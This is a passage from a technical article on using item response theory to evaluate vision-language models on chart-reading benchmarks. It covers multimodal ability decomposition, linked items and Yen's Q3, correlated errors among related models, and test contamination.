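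In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi and colleagues tried to separate such parts by presenting every question in four formats: with the image and text, with the text only, with the image only, and with neither. In the last format, a model sees at most the instructions and the answer options. Let I be 1 if the model gets the image and 0 otherwise, and let T do the same for the text. A model's ability in a given format is

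θ = θ(base) + I × θ(image) + T × θ(text) + I × T × θ(cross)

The last part, cross-modal ability, counts only when both inputs are present. The difficulty of an item has four corresponding parts:

b = b(base) − I × b(image) − T × b(text) − I × T × b(cross)

The minus signs mean that each input makes the item easier, so the name "cross-modal difficulty" for b(cross) is confusing. A high value means that the image and text together help a lot, beyond what each contributes alone.

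The simpler version of the method puts these values into the 2PL, with a discrimination that also has four parts. Suppose a model has abilities of 0.5 (base), 0.2 (image), 0.3 (text) and 1.5 (cross), and the discrimination is 1 in every format. Item A needs both inputs and has difficulty parts of 3, 0.2, 0.3 and 2, in the same order. Item B has parts of 3, 0, 2.5 and 0, because its text nearly gives the answer away.

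| What the model receives | Chance on item A | Chance on item B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8% | 8% |
| Image only | 11% | 9% |
| Text only | 13% | 57% |
| Image and text | 88% | 88% |

In the ordinary format the two items look identical. The difference appears only when the researcher withholds the image.

In that ordinary format, the four ability parts also add up to a single number, so the simpler version is just the 2PL again. It cannot show that models need several abilities to describe their results on a normal test. The fuller version can, because it gives each part of the ability its own discrimination:

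P(correct) = σ(a(base)θ(base) + I × a(image)θ(image) + T × a(text)θ(text) + I × T × a(cross)θ(cross) − b)

The last three ability terms in the published formula have minus signs. This is presumably a mistake, because it would mean that models that are better at reading images fail more often.

Uebayashi and colleagues fitted both versions to the answers of 24 vision-language models on 900 questions from MMMU (university-level problems), 1,000 from MathVista (maths with figures, including some graphs) and 1,000 from SEED-Bench (general image questions). On MMMU, the best model had high cross-modal ability, while the next two relied more on text. To test whether the method could find good questions, they mixed in an equal number of faulty ones, made by swapping images or text between questions. The simpler version needed 3% of the mixed MMMU pool to produce a ranking of the models that had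 a correlation of 0.9 with the original, while the fuller version needed 30% of the mixed MathVista pool.

The extra parts did not clearly improve predictions of individual answers. Both versions and ordinary IRT had an area under the curve of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method is therefore better supported as a way to find questions that models can answer without the image than as proof of separate abilities.

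The multimodal method's labels for questions are only moderately accurate. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, had people judge whether 3,000 questions from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench could be solved from the image alone, the text alone, either one alone, or only both together. The method agreed with these judgments 55.8% of the time, compared with 46.2% for ordinary IRT and 25% for random labels. Its accuracy was clearly lower when Zhang and colleagues used only four or six models. In Uebayashi and colleagues' own check with crowd workers, the correlation between cross-modal difficulty and how much people gained from having both inputs was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. The crowd workers answered only 23% of the MathVista questions correctly, so the MathVista result is weak evidence about people who can solve them.

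### Extracting values and calculating with them

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, separately tested the steps in answering chart questions. They wrote 1,077 questions about 359 charts from ChartQA. Each question requires the model to compare, subtract or add two values, such as the heights of two bars. In one condition, the model only had to report the two values. In another, it received the correct values without the chart and calculated the answer. In the third, it answered directly from the chart.

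| Model | Extracting the values | Calculating from given values | Answering from the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 99.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2% | 98.1% | 61.6% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5% | 94.3% | 58.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was almost 4 points better than MiniCPM-V 4.5 at extracting values and 11 points worse at calculating. With more than a thousand questions, both differences are too large to be chance, so these models differ in at least two ways. Ranking the five models by final score gives the same order as ranking them by extraction, so Qwen2.5's weakness in arithmetic doesn't show.

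In 40.2% to 75.6% of the wrong direct answers, the same model had extracted the values correctly and had also calculated correctly when given the values. Wang and colleagues call these composition failures. Qwen2.5 was the weakest model at calculating but the best at combining the two steps. Of the questions where it succeeded at both steps separately, it answered 20.5% wrong when asked directly, compared with 28% to 38% for the other models. Passing each model's extracted values back to it as text raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points without any training.

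These percentages probably overstate how common composition failures are. The direct condition did not ask for written reasoning, and a model that answers immediately has to do every step at once. Qwen3.5 had no composition failures on a different set of chart questions with longer arithmetic, where it wrote brief calculations unprompted. Wang and colleagues also examined 443 human-written ChartQA questions, where composition failures made up 23.0% of Qwen2.5's errors and 13.3% of Molmo's. All five models are small, and larger ones may combine the steps more reliably.

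A model can also answer correctly after extracting the wrong values. For example, it can misread two bars slightly and still pick the taller one. Wang and colleagues trained models to write down the values before answering, and 2.7% to 6.3% of the models' correct answers on charts contained a wrong value.

### Reading the chart or recalling the fact

A model can also answer a chart question from memory. Lee and colleagues call an answer visually correct if it matches the chart and factually correct if it matches the real world. When the chart shows true data, a correct answer is both, so nobody can tell whether the model read the chart. When the chart contradicts the facts, an answer that matches the chart shows that the model read it, but one that matches the facts is ambiguous, because the model may have misread the chart or read it correctly and still answered from memory.

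To resolve that ambiguity, Lee and colleagues calculated an index of whether each model tends to answer from the chart or from prior knowledge, adjusting for its ability to read the charts. Most of the 15 models tended to answer from the chart and a minority from prior knowledge, though several had an index too close to zero to classify with confidence. This tendency explains why Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B had similar scores on the VLAT but very different ones when the charts were false. The tendency may be closer to a preference than an ability, since instructions to follow the chart or the facts changed it in some models.

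A factor analysis of ordinary VLAT answers would probably have missed this difference. Such an analysis can find a second ability only if some items depend on it more than others. The VLAT's data mostly agree with the facts, so reading and recall lead to the same answers throughout the test. Finding a single factor in a chart benchmark therefore doesn't rule out differences between models that its items don't reveal.

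### When one score is enough

A single score is enough to rank models on questions like those in the test if the models differ widely in strength. Lee and colleagues' 15 models, for example, kept roughly the same order even when the charts were false. A single score is also enough to track one model through training if the developers only want to know whether it is improving overall.

People choosing between two models with similar overall scores need a profile, which gives separate scores for different skills. They also need one if their intended use has a different mix of questions from the test. A company that needs exact values from charts needs to know how well the model extracts them, while one that analyses surprising results needs to know how often the model follows a chart that contradicts common knowledge. Developers also need a profile to decide what to fix, because better vision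 would not help a model that already extracts the right values but fails to use them.

A profile of scores by chart type needs many more items than a single overall score. If two models each answer around 80% of a group of items correctly, the group needs about 120 items for a gap of 10 percentage points to be statistically significant. The VLAT has only three to seven items per chart type, so differences between models on its maps or pie charts are mostly noise. Running the same items more often would measure performance on those items more precisely, but would not show how a model does on other maps.

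Researchers do not appear to have compared one-ability and several-ability IRT models on chart items across a large set of vision-language models. A first attempt could use the CharXiv matrix to compare the models' scores on descriptive and reasoning questions. If the two scores correlated almost perfectly, even among the stronger half of the models, a single θ would be enough for this benchmark. A correlation of 0.8 would be harder to interpret, because with 37 models its 95% interval would run from 0.64 to 0.89.

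## Are a model's answers independent once its ability is known?

The VLAT has 53 questions about 12 charts, and CharXiv has five about each of 1,000 charts, so a model that misreads one axis can get several answers wrong. Local independence fails when some models misread a chart and equally able ones do not, because answers to the items on that chart then tend to be right or wrong together, even among models with the same θ. A chart that is hard for every model does not violate the assumption, because the higher difficulty of its items already accounts for the extra errors.

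A model's answers to CharXiv's questions are likely to be linked even once its ability is known. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) drew each chart's four descriptive questions from 19 templates, some of which overlap. One template asks how many labels the legend has, and another asks for their names, so a model that overlooks a label would get both wrong. In figures with several panels, the questions refer to a panel by its position, and a model that looks at the wrong panel could fail several questions. On figures with six or more panels, descriptive accuracy fell by 10% to 30% for commercial models and by 30% to 50% for open ones.

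Whether the answers are independent also depends on how researchers present the questions. Suppose a model misreads the axis of a certain chart half of the time, and all five questions about the chart depend on that axis. If the model gets the questions in one conversation and reads the axis only once, it will score either zero or five. If it gets each question in a new conversation, it has to read the axis each time, and it will fail all five only about 3% of the time. Even then, success on the five questions would still be correlated across models with the same θ if some of them misread this axis and others never do.

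### Measuring links between items

The most common check for linked items is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. It uses residuals. A residual, d, is the respondent's answer (1 or 0) minus the probability of success that the fitted item response model gives for that respondent:

d = answer − P(correct)

Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all respondents. The table shows the calculation for six invented models answering two items about the same chart, with Rasch difficulties of 0 and 0.5.

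| Model | θ | Item 1: P | Answer | Residual | Item 2: P | Answer | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |
| B | −1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.82 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| E | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.38 |
| F | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.73 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.38 |

The correlation between the two columns of residuals is 0.33. Model B contributes most, because it is a weak model that unexpectedly got both items right. With only six models, a correlation this size could easily be due to chance.

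Q3 tends to be slightly negative even when the items are independent. Fitting the Rasch model sets each respondent's θ so that the predicted score matches the actual one, so the respondent's residuals add up to zero. A positive residual on one item must therefore come with negative residuals on others. For a test of n items, this lowers the average Q3 to about −1/(n − 1), which is −0.02 for the VLAT and practically zero for CharXiv.

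Researchers have used cut-offs for Q3 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. In *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) simulated tests without any linked items and found that no single cut-off suits every test, because the largest Q3 that arises by chance grows with the number of items and shrinks with the number of respondents. They recommend simulating answers from the fitted model to find a cut-off for each dataset. As a rough guide, they suggest treating items as linked if their Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average, but their simulations had 10 to 20 items and at least 200 respondents.

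In their example, teachers rated hyperactivity in 566 Danish schoolchildren on a nine-item scale. "Blurts out answers" and "Difficulty awaiting turn" had a Q3 of 0.34, while the average over all pairs was −0.12. The largest Q3 was below 0.19 in 95% of the simulated datasets, so the link between the two items was very unlikely to be due to chance.

### How much linked items reduce precision

Linked items contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If each chart has m items, and the residuals of items on the same chart correlate at r, the error variance of an ability estimate is larger than the reported one by a factor of about

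1 + (m − 1)r

The VLAT has 4.4 items per chart on average. With r = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 3.4 × 0.2 = 1.68, so the true standard error is √1.68, or about 1.3, times the reported one. It would be slightly larger because some charts have as many as seven items.

| Residual correlation within a chart | True standard error / reported one | Independent items that the 53 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 53 |
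| 0.05 | 1.08 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 20 |

A model with an 80% chance of success on every VLAT item had a standard error of 0.34 in the earlier example. With r = 0.2, the true standard error would be 0.45. If two such models had estimates 1.0 apart, the difference would seem statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with the true standard error it would not be (p = 0.11). On CharXiv, the standard error would also grow by a third, but with 5,000 items it could still be as low as about 0.04.

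There is no known measurement of r for vision-language models on the VLAT, so the value of 0.2 is only an illustration. The larger standard error applies only if the 12 charts are meant to represent charts in general. Someone who wanted to know only how well a model reads these 12 charts could treat its misreadings of them as part of its ability.

### Evidence from text benchmarks

Li and colleagues calculated Q3 for the five text benchmarks in ATLAS. On HellaSwag, the average Q3 was 0.004, and 1.0% of item pairs were more than 0.20 above that average. The share was highest on TruthfulQA (2.1%) and lowest on the grade-school maths problems (0.2%). These correlations are too large to be due to chance, which would typically move a correlation by only about 0.02 with almost 3,500 models answering the HellaSwag items. Li and colleagues suspect that shared templates or overlapping topics cause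 them, and conclude that local independence holds reasonably well overall.

The average is weak evidence for that conclusion, because fitting the abilities keeps it close to zero in any case. The small share of linked pairs is better evidence, but a similar share on a chart benchmark would not be reassuring. Only 10,000 of CharXiv's 12.5 million item pairs share a chart, so even if all of those were strongly linked, they would be less than 0.1% of the total. On the VLAT, by contrast, about 7% of pairs share a chart.

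HellaSwag's average residual correlation of 0.004 would increase the standard error of a 41-item test by only 8%, but ATLAS's actual errors were about twice as large as its standard error implied. Linked items probably account for little of that gap, unless the adaptive selection happened to choose them more often than other items.

Ali (2026) studied this in more detail in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. Ali started from the idea that a language model lacking some piece of knowledge should fail every question that needs it. Across a set of models, those questions would then be right or wrong together. To test whether shared knowledge causes such patterns, Ali looked for links between the answers of a single model over many runs, then across 24 models.

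A model's knowledge does not change between runs, so each question has a fixed chance of a correct answer. Missing knowledge only lowers that chance. If a model tends to get two questions right in the same runs and wrong in the same runs, the cause must be something the questions share within a run.

Ali's test uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between questions. If the questions are independent, chance alone produces eigenvalues up to a limit of about

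(1 + √(questions/runs))²

Llama-3-8B answered 173 questions correctly in between 5% and 95% of its 100 runs, so the limit for the eigenvalues is (1 + √1.73)², or 5.36. A larger eigenvalue would be evidence that some group of questions is linked. Because the formula is exact only for very large tables, Ali also compared each result with 1,000 simulated tables of independent answers.

In twelve experiments, he gave every answer its own random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes while generating text. None of the twelve had an eigenvalue above the limit. In three others, all questions in a run shared either a seed or a few-shot prompt (one that begins with several solved examples), and all three went well beyond what the simulations produced. These are the results for two models on the knowledge benchmark MMLU:

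| Model | What the questions in a run share | Questions | Limit | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Nothing | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | Solved examples | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nothing | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Solved examples | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 |

A shared seed links questions because the model uses the same random numbers for each of them. If those numbers favour the letter B, the model is more likely to choose B on every question in that run. It then scores higher on questions whose correct answer is B and lower on the others. These effects cancel out in the total score, so a researcher who looked only at how much that score varied between runs would miss the link between questions.

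Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from the solved examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its answers agreed more between runs that shared an example.

### Why the eigenvalue test could miss chart sets

Ali's test detects a weak correlation across many questions more reliably than a stronger one among a few. If n questions all correlate at r, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + (n − 1)r. When all 173 of Llama-3-8B's questions correlate at about 0.025, the eigenvalue is 5.3, and the test detected the correlation in every simulation. When only nine questions correlate, at about 0.1, the eigenvalue is 1.8. Ali found that the test detected such a group in 23% of simulations with Qwen2.5-7B's success rates and 11% with Llama-3-8B's. When no questions were correlated, it gave false alarms in 4.6% of simulations for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.3% for Llama-3-8B.

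Questions that share a chart form this kind of small group. Five CharXiv items with a residual correlation of 0.2 would also produce an eigenvalue of 1.8. The limit for a matrix of 37 models and 5,000 items is about 159, so the test would have no realistic chance of detecting such a group.

When researchers know in advance which questions might be linked, comparing those pairs directly with other pairs works better. Ali did this for questions on the same school or university subject. The average correlation between such questions within a model was −0.018 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.002 for Llama-3-8B, no higher than for other pairs. Researchers could make the same comparison for questions about the same chart.

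### Letter preferences and sibling models

For the comparison across models, Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 language models from ten families. Differences in ability alone make the answers correlate, so he compared the eigenvalues of the real answers with those of answers simulated from item response models with a single ability.

The first eigenvalue reflected overall ability. The second, 49.9, was larger than in over 99% of the simulations, and the pattern behind it followed the letter of the correct answer. Ali found this by repeating the test three times with the answer options moved to different letters. If the pattern had come from a second ability or a shared gap in knowledge, each question should have kept its position in it. The questions' new positions correlated at only −0.06 to 0.16 with their own earlier positions, but at 0.60 to 0.64 with the earlier positions of questions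 that previously had the same correct letter.

Much of this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies and so appeared able to answer questions whose correct answer was A. Without this model, the second eigenvalue fell to 35.0, within the range of the simulations, while removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4. A smaller excess remained in the later eigenvalues. One weak model that favors a particular letter can therefore add an apparent second dimension to a response matrix. Counting how often each model picks each letter may be enough to reveal this problem.

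Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all four arrangements. A model that guesses with a fixed preference for certain letters would have at most a 1 in 256 chance of getting a question right under this rule. Most of the extra structure disappeared, and the rest was barely significant (p = 0.026 against the 2PL and 0.041 against the Rasch model) on a test that gives slightly too many false alarms. In simulations, the test detected a second ability more than 90% of the time when that ability was as important as the first, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as important.

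The remaining structure came partly from sibling models, such as successive releases of the same model. Ali had listed four groups of siblings before running this test. When he kept only one model from each group, the excess was no longer significant, whichever models he kept. When he instead removed the same number of other models at random, the excess stayed significant in all 24 trials. Two pairs of siblings stood out. After the 2PL had accounted for ability, the answers of Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini had a correlation of 0.40, and those of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.27, while the average pair of models had a correlation of −0.04. But another pair of siblings, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, had a correlation of only 0.03.

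This result is fragile, because the excess also became insignificant without Llama-3.2-1B, or without the 217 questions to which at least one model gave an unreadable reply. Ali singled out the two pairs only after seeing the data, and he did not test why they fail together. Still, the result shows that related models, which violate respondent independence, can make questions look linked. A researcher who finds linked chart questions should repeat the analysis with one model per family.

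### How to test chart items

These text benchmarks are weak evidence about charts because most of their questions do not share an image or other material that a model could misread. The CharXiv matrix from Stanford AIMS Lab could provide a direct test. Individual Q3 values would be of little use because, with 37 models, each would vary by about 0.16 by chance. Even if all items were independent, about one pair in nine would have a value above 0.20. The average over thousands of pairs would be much more precise.

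A researcher would fit the Rasch model to the matrix, calculate the residuals, and average Q3 over all pairs of items that share a chart. They would then shuffle the items between charts many times, swapping only items with the same template, and recalculate the average each time. If the real average were higher than almost all of the shuffled ones, that would be evidence that sharing a chart links the answers. With 6,000 pairs or more, chance would move the average by only about 0.002, so even a weak link would be visible if it were typical across charts. The average might still not reveal very strong links in only a few charts.

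The swaps have to stay within a template because items with the same template may be linked even when their charts differ. The open model IDEFICS 2 Chatty correctly answered 86% of the questions about the highest value on a colour scale, compared with 69% for Claude 3 Opus. Yet it scored only 42% on all the descriptive questions, compared with 72% for Claude. Many charts have no colour scale, so the correct answer is "Not Applicable", and IDEFICS probably did well on these questions because it readily gave that answer. However, it failed nearly 90% of the questions about titles and axis labels that did not exist. Grading could also link these items, since GPT-4o assessed descriptive answers in batches of five from the same template.

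One of the four descriptive questions on every chart is deliberately unanswerable, and the researcher should analyse these questions separately. A model that answers "Not Applicable" too readily will get the unanswerable question right and the others wrong. That would create a negative correlation within charts, which could hide a positive correlation caused by misreading the chart. Without the unanswerable questions, each chart has four items and six pairs of items, or 6,000 pairs in all.

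If the links were strongest in figures with several panels, models reading the wrong panel would be a likely cause. Some links might also reflect the interactions between models and items that Luo and colleagues found on text tasks.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use only one item per chart. This would leave the VLAT with 12 items and raise the standard error for the model at 80% to 0.72, compared with 0.45 for all 53 items with a residual correlation of 0.2. Dropping items corrects the reported standard error but does not make the estimate more precise. For a new test, it is better to spread the questions over more charts. A test with 53 questions on 53 charts would cost no more to run than the VLAT, but it would take more work to create.

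Researchers can also score each chart as a unit, for example from 0 to 5 for a chart with five items. The partial credit model, an extension of the Rasch model, gives each score its own probability. For the hyperactivity scale, Christensen and colleagues found that combining linked items gave a better fit and more information than deleting some of them. But the combined score doesn't show which question a model failed, and estimating the probabilities of six scores per chart requires many respondents. With 37 models, some scores would rarely occur.

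A testlet model keeps the separate items and adds a term for the chart. A testlet is a group of items that share material, and the 2PL becomes

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b + γ))

Here γ is how much better or worse this model does on this chart than its ability predicts. It has the same value for all items on the chart and averages zero across models. If γ were always zero, the formula would be the ordinary 2PL. The standard deviation of γ indicates how strongly items on the same chart are linked. For medium-difficulty items with a = 1, a residual correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1. This is a large effect, since a γ of −1.1 would lower a model's chance of answering an item correctly from 80% to 57%.

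The testlet model gives wider, more realistic standard errors without discarding any answers. But it has to estimate a γ for every model on every chart, which for CharXiv means 37,000 values, each based on five answers. Assuming the same standard deviation for all charts makes this manageable, but it ignores that some charts are easier to misread than others. On the VLAT, γ would also be hard to interpret because the test has only one chart of each type. A low γ on the map could mean that the model misread this map or that it is bad at reading maps in general.

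Links between answers that come from how researchers run the test are easier to prevent. With almost no extra work, researchers can give every question its own conversation and every answer its own seed, and record the seeds so that others can repeat the test. If the prompt contains solved examples, each question should get its own random selection. Wang, Xia and colleagues used the seed 42 throughout for GPT-4o, but at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. The shared seed should therefore have had little effect on their results, but it could matter if someone repeated the test at a higher temperature to estimate success rates.

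A model that prefers one answer letter has an advantage on items where that letter is correct. Averaging its results over every possible position of the correct answer prevents this, but would require 177 presentations of the VLAT's items instead of 53. Averaging also avoids the extra difficulty of counting only items that a model gets right in every position. Under that stricter rule, a model with an independent 90% chance of answering correctly in each of four positions would pass an item only 66% of the time.

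## What happens when the test-takers share training data?

Shared training data creates two problems for researchers who calibrate chart questions on models. Models that learned from the same material tend to make the same mistakes, so responses from 37 such models may provide much less evidence than responses from 37 unrelated ones. Some models may also have been trained on the test itself, so their right answers may come from memory. A remedy for one problem often doesn't fix the other, because unrelated models can all have memorized the VLAT, and two versions of one model can fail the same new items.

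### How models come to make the same mistakes

Developers train on much of the same public web data, so if web pages commonly describe a type of chart incorrectly, many models can learn the same error. Fine-tuned models inherit their base model's knowledge and gaps. Many open vision-language models also reuse a published image encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP. If the encoder turns two similar shades on a map into nearly the same numbers, the language model can hardly distinguish the regions. Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which can pass on those models' mistakes. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it is related to both the Llama and DeepSeek families.

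*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a text question wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, which has 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

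On the Hugging Face questions, being from the same company raised two models' agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more often. Accuracy mattered most on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Being from the same company added only 2.2 points there.

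On HELM, the vision-language model Llama 3.2 90B Vision and a related text model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the same option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. These were text questions, so the figure doesn't measure how the vision model reads charts. But it suggests that vision-language models built on the same language model will share many mistakes in the parts of a chart question that need knowledge or calculation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between those two models, so grouping models by family name can miss closely related ones.

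There is much less evidence from charts. On the 53 new VLAT-style items written by Seto and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro succeeded less than half the time on four and Gemini 3 Flash on three. Both models fell below half on the same two items, which involved reading a value from the scatterplot and finding the extreme value on the stacked area chart. If each model's failures fell on random items, an overlap of two or more would happen about 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 never got either item right. Shared training could explain this overlap, but so could items that are hard for any model, or mistakes in the answer key.

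### Shared error or a hard item?

A response matrix records only part of what Kim and colleagues measured. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) splits shared error into two factors, joint failure and error agreement. Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on 100 questions, both are wrong on 40 of them, and they give the same wrong answer on 24 of those 40. Their joint failure is 0.40, their error agreement is 0.60, and the product is 0.24. A matrix of zeros and ones records the 40 joint failures but not the 24 matching answers. The 60% on HELM is an error agreement, and it could be high even if models failed together no more often than IRT predicts.

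An attractive wrong option is enough to produce high error agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On the VLAT's oil chart, a reader who places the line slightly too low will probably choose $47.82, whatever caused the misreading.

Wrong answer keys have a similar effect and may partly explain why accurate models look more alike. As a model makes fewer real mistakes, wrong keys account for a larger share of its recorded errors, and other accurate models would give the same answers to the questions with wrong keys.

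Respondent independence concerns the joint failures that remain after IRT accounts for ability and difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) looked for such failures in answers from the same two leaderboards. When their model included ability but gave all items the same difficulty, the residuals of most pairs of language models were clearly positively correlated. When they let difficulty vary between items, the correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative. Most of the apparent resemblance could therefore come from models succeeding on the same easy questions and failing the same hard ones.

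The method itself causes part of this drop, for the same reason that Q3 tends to be slightly negative. Once each item has its own difficulty, the average correlation between m models is close to −1/(m − 1), however much the models have in common. Ali's 24 models had an average of −0.04, which matches the formula. An item response model can therefore detect that siblings resemble each other more than other pairs do, but not that all the models share a weakness, because that weakness becomes part of the item's difficulty.

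In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted the item response model only to OpenAI's models on HELM, and the correlations between those models looked like noise. Correlations among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simple kind of prediction program, that they had trained to predict people's incomes. When all the respondents in a sample are similar, the failures they share raise the estimated difficulty of the questions instead of showing up as correlations.

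Adding abilities to the item response model can also hide similarities between models from the same family. When the item response model had two abilities, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which matched their developers more closely than the kinds of question they answered well. A researcher who finds a second ability in chart answers should check whether it merely separates one developer's models from another's.

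Two further studies from 2026 suggest that models from different families share much of their error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 between models, using measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike. Shared training text could explain this, but so could the way the questions were constructed or errors in the answer key.

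Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how much joint error comes from the models' error rates and how much from correlation. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, the share of items that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two chart readers that each fail 10% of the items would both fail 1% of them if their errors were independent. They would both fail 4.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% if it were 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them when 15 open models judged whether written claims were true. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The difference was smaller, 0.36 against 0.30, when they included only the three families with more than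 one model. These correlations partly reflect some claims being harder than others, so they are not estimates of the residual correlation in an IRT model.

### What related models do to calibration

Calibration estimates the item parameters by maximizing the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole response matrix given those parameters. The likelihood multiplies one factor for each row, as if every row came from an unrelated respondent. In a calibration without a prior, including each row four times would leave the difficulty estimates unchanged but halve their reported standard errors. It would also quadruple the statistic used to test whether one extra parameter improves the model's fit, so a value of 1.5 would become 6 and exceed the test's threshold of 3.84.

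Sibling models differ somewhat, so the loss is smaller than with exact copies. If each family has m models whose residuals correlate at r, the error variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, as it is for items that share a chart. The effective number of respondents is the number of models divided by the design effect. The table applies this to 37 models of known ability in families of about four, for an item that half of them solve.

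| Residual correlation within families | Design effect | Effective number of models | Standard error of the solve rate | Standard error of the Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 37 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.03 | 1.1 | 34 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.27 | 1.8 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 17 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

Ali's three pairs of siblings had correlations of 0.03, 0.27 and 0.40 on text questions. There is no known measurement of this correlation for vision-language models on charts. A shared image encoder might raise it, so 0.50 is a cautious assumption.

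Adding more models from the same family helps very little. With a correlation of 0.50, a family provides at most as much information as 1/0.50, or two, unrelated models, even if it has hundreds of members. The 1/√N rule from the simulations by Takayama and Shimizu holds only for independent respondents. With nine families and a correlation of 0.50, the standard error of an item's estimated difficulty could not fall below 0.47, however many models each family had. This matters for public leaderboards, where thousands of models may descend from a few base models.

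Related models can also bias an item's estimated difficulty. Suppose that 12 models of average ability (θ = 0) answer an item on a stacked area chart. Eight belong to one family that usually reads the top edge of a band as its value, so they have a 10% chance of success. The other four have a 70% chance. The expected solve rate is 30%, which gives a Rasch difficulty of 0.85, but for models outside the family the difficulty is −0.85. A new, unrelated model of average ability would get credit for solving a hard item even though the item is easy for most kinds of model.

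If the family is also weak on other items, the 2PL will tend to attribute the gap to ability and overestimate the item's discrimination. An adaptive test would then choose this item especially often.

### Has the model already seen the test?

The VLAT has been public since 2017, so any current vision-language model could have been trained on its charts, questions and answers. Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, suspected this after GPT-4 kept giving the published answers to some questions in a pilot test. A model that read the charts correctly would also give those answers, so the pilot alone is weak evidence that GPT-4 was trained on the test.

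The researchers therefore rebuilt all 12 charts with random values so that every correct answer differed from the original. GPT-4 and an early Gemini model answered each of the 53 items 120 times. GPT-4 beat the human scores from the original VLAT on only 14 items, and Gemini beat them on 15. Each model beat random guessing on fewer than half of the items.

GPT-4 correctly named the month with the lowest oil price only 2% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. A score so far below chance means the model consistently chose other options. It may have drawn on the VLAT's answer or the real oil prices in its training data, or misread the chart the same way each time.

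Hong and colleagues also replaced names such as countries, products and political parties with neutral labels. On the 40 questions where this was possible, GPT-4's average accuracy across charts rose from 31% to 42%, and Gemini's from 39% to 43%. On the chart about political parties, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 4% to 37%. The names had apparently led GPT-4 to rely on something other than the chart, which could have been either real-world facts or its memory of the published test.

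To measure the benefit of exposure, researchers need to give the same models both versions. Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025), in *Charts-of-Thought*, did this with another set of rebuilt charts. The scores, out of 53, include the penalty for guessing:

| Model | Original VLAT | Rebuilt VLAT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.17 | 49.44 |
| GPT-4.5 | 34.33 | 35.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 33.50 | 42.78 |

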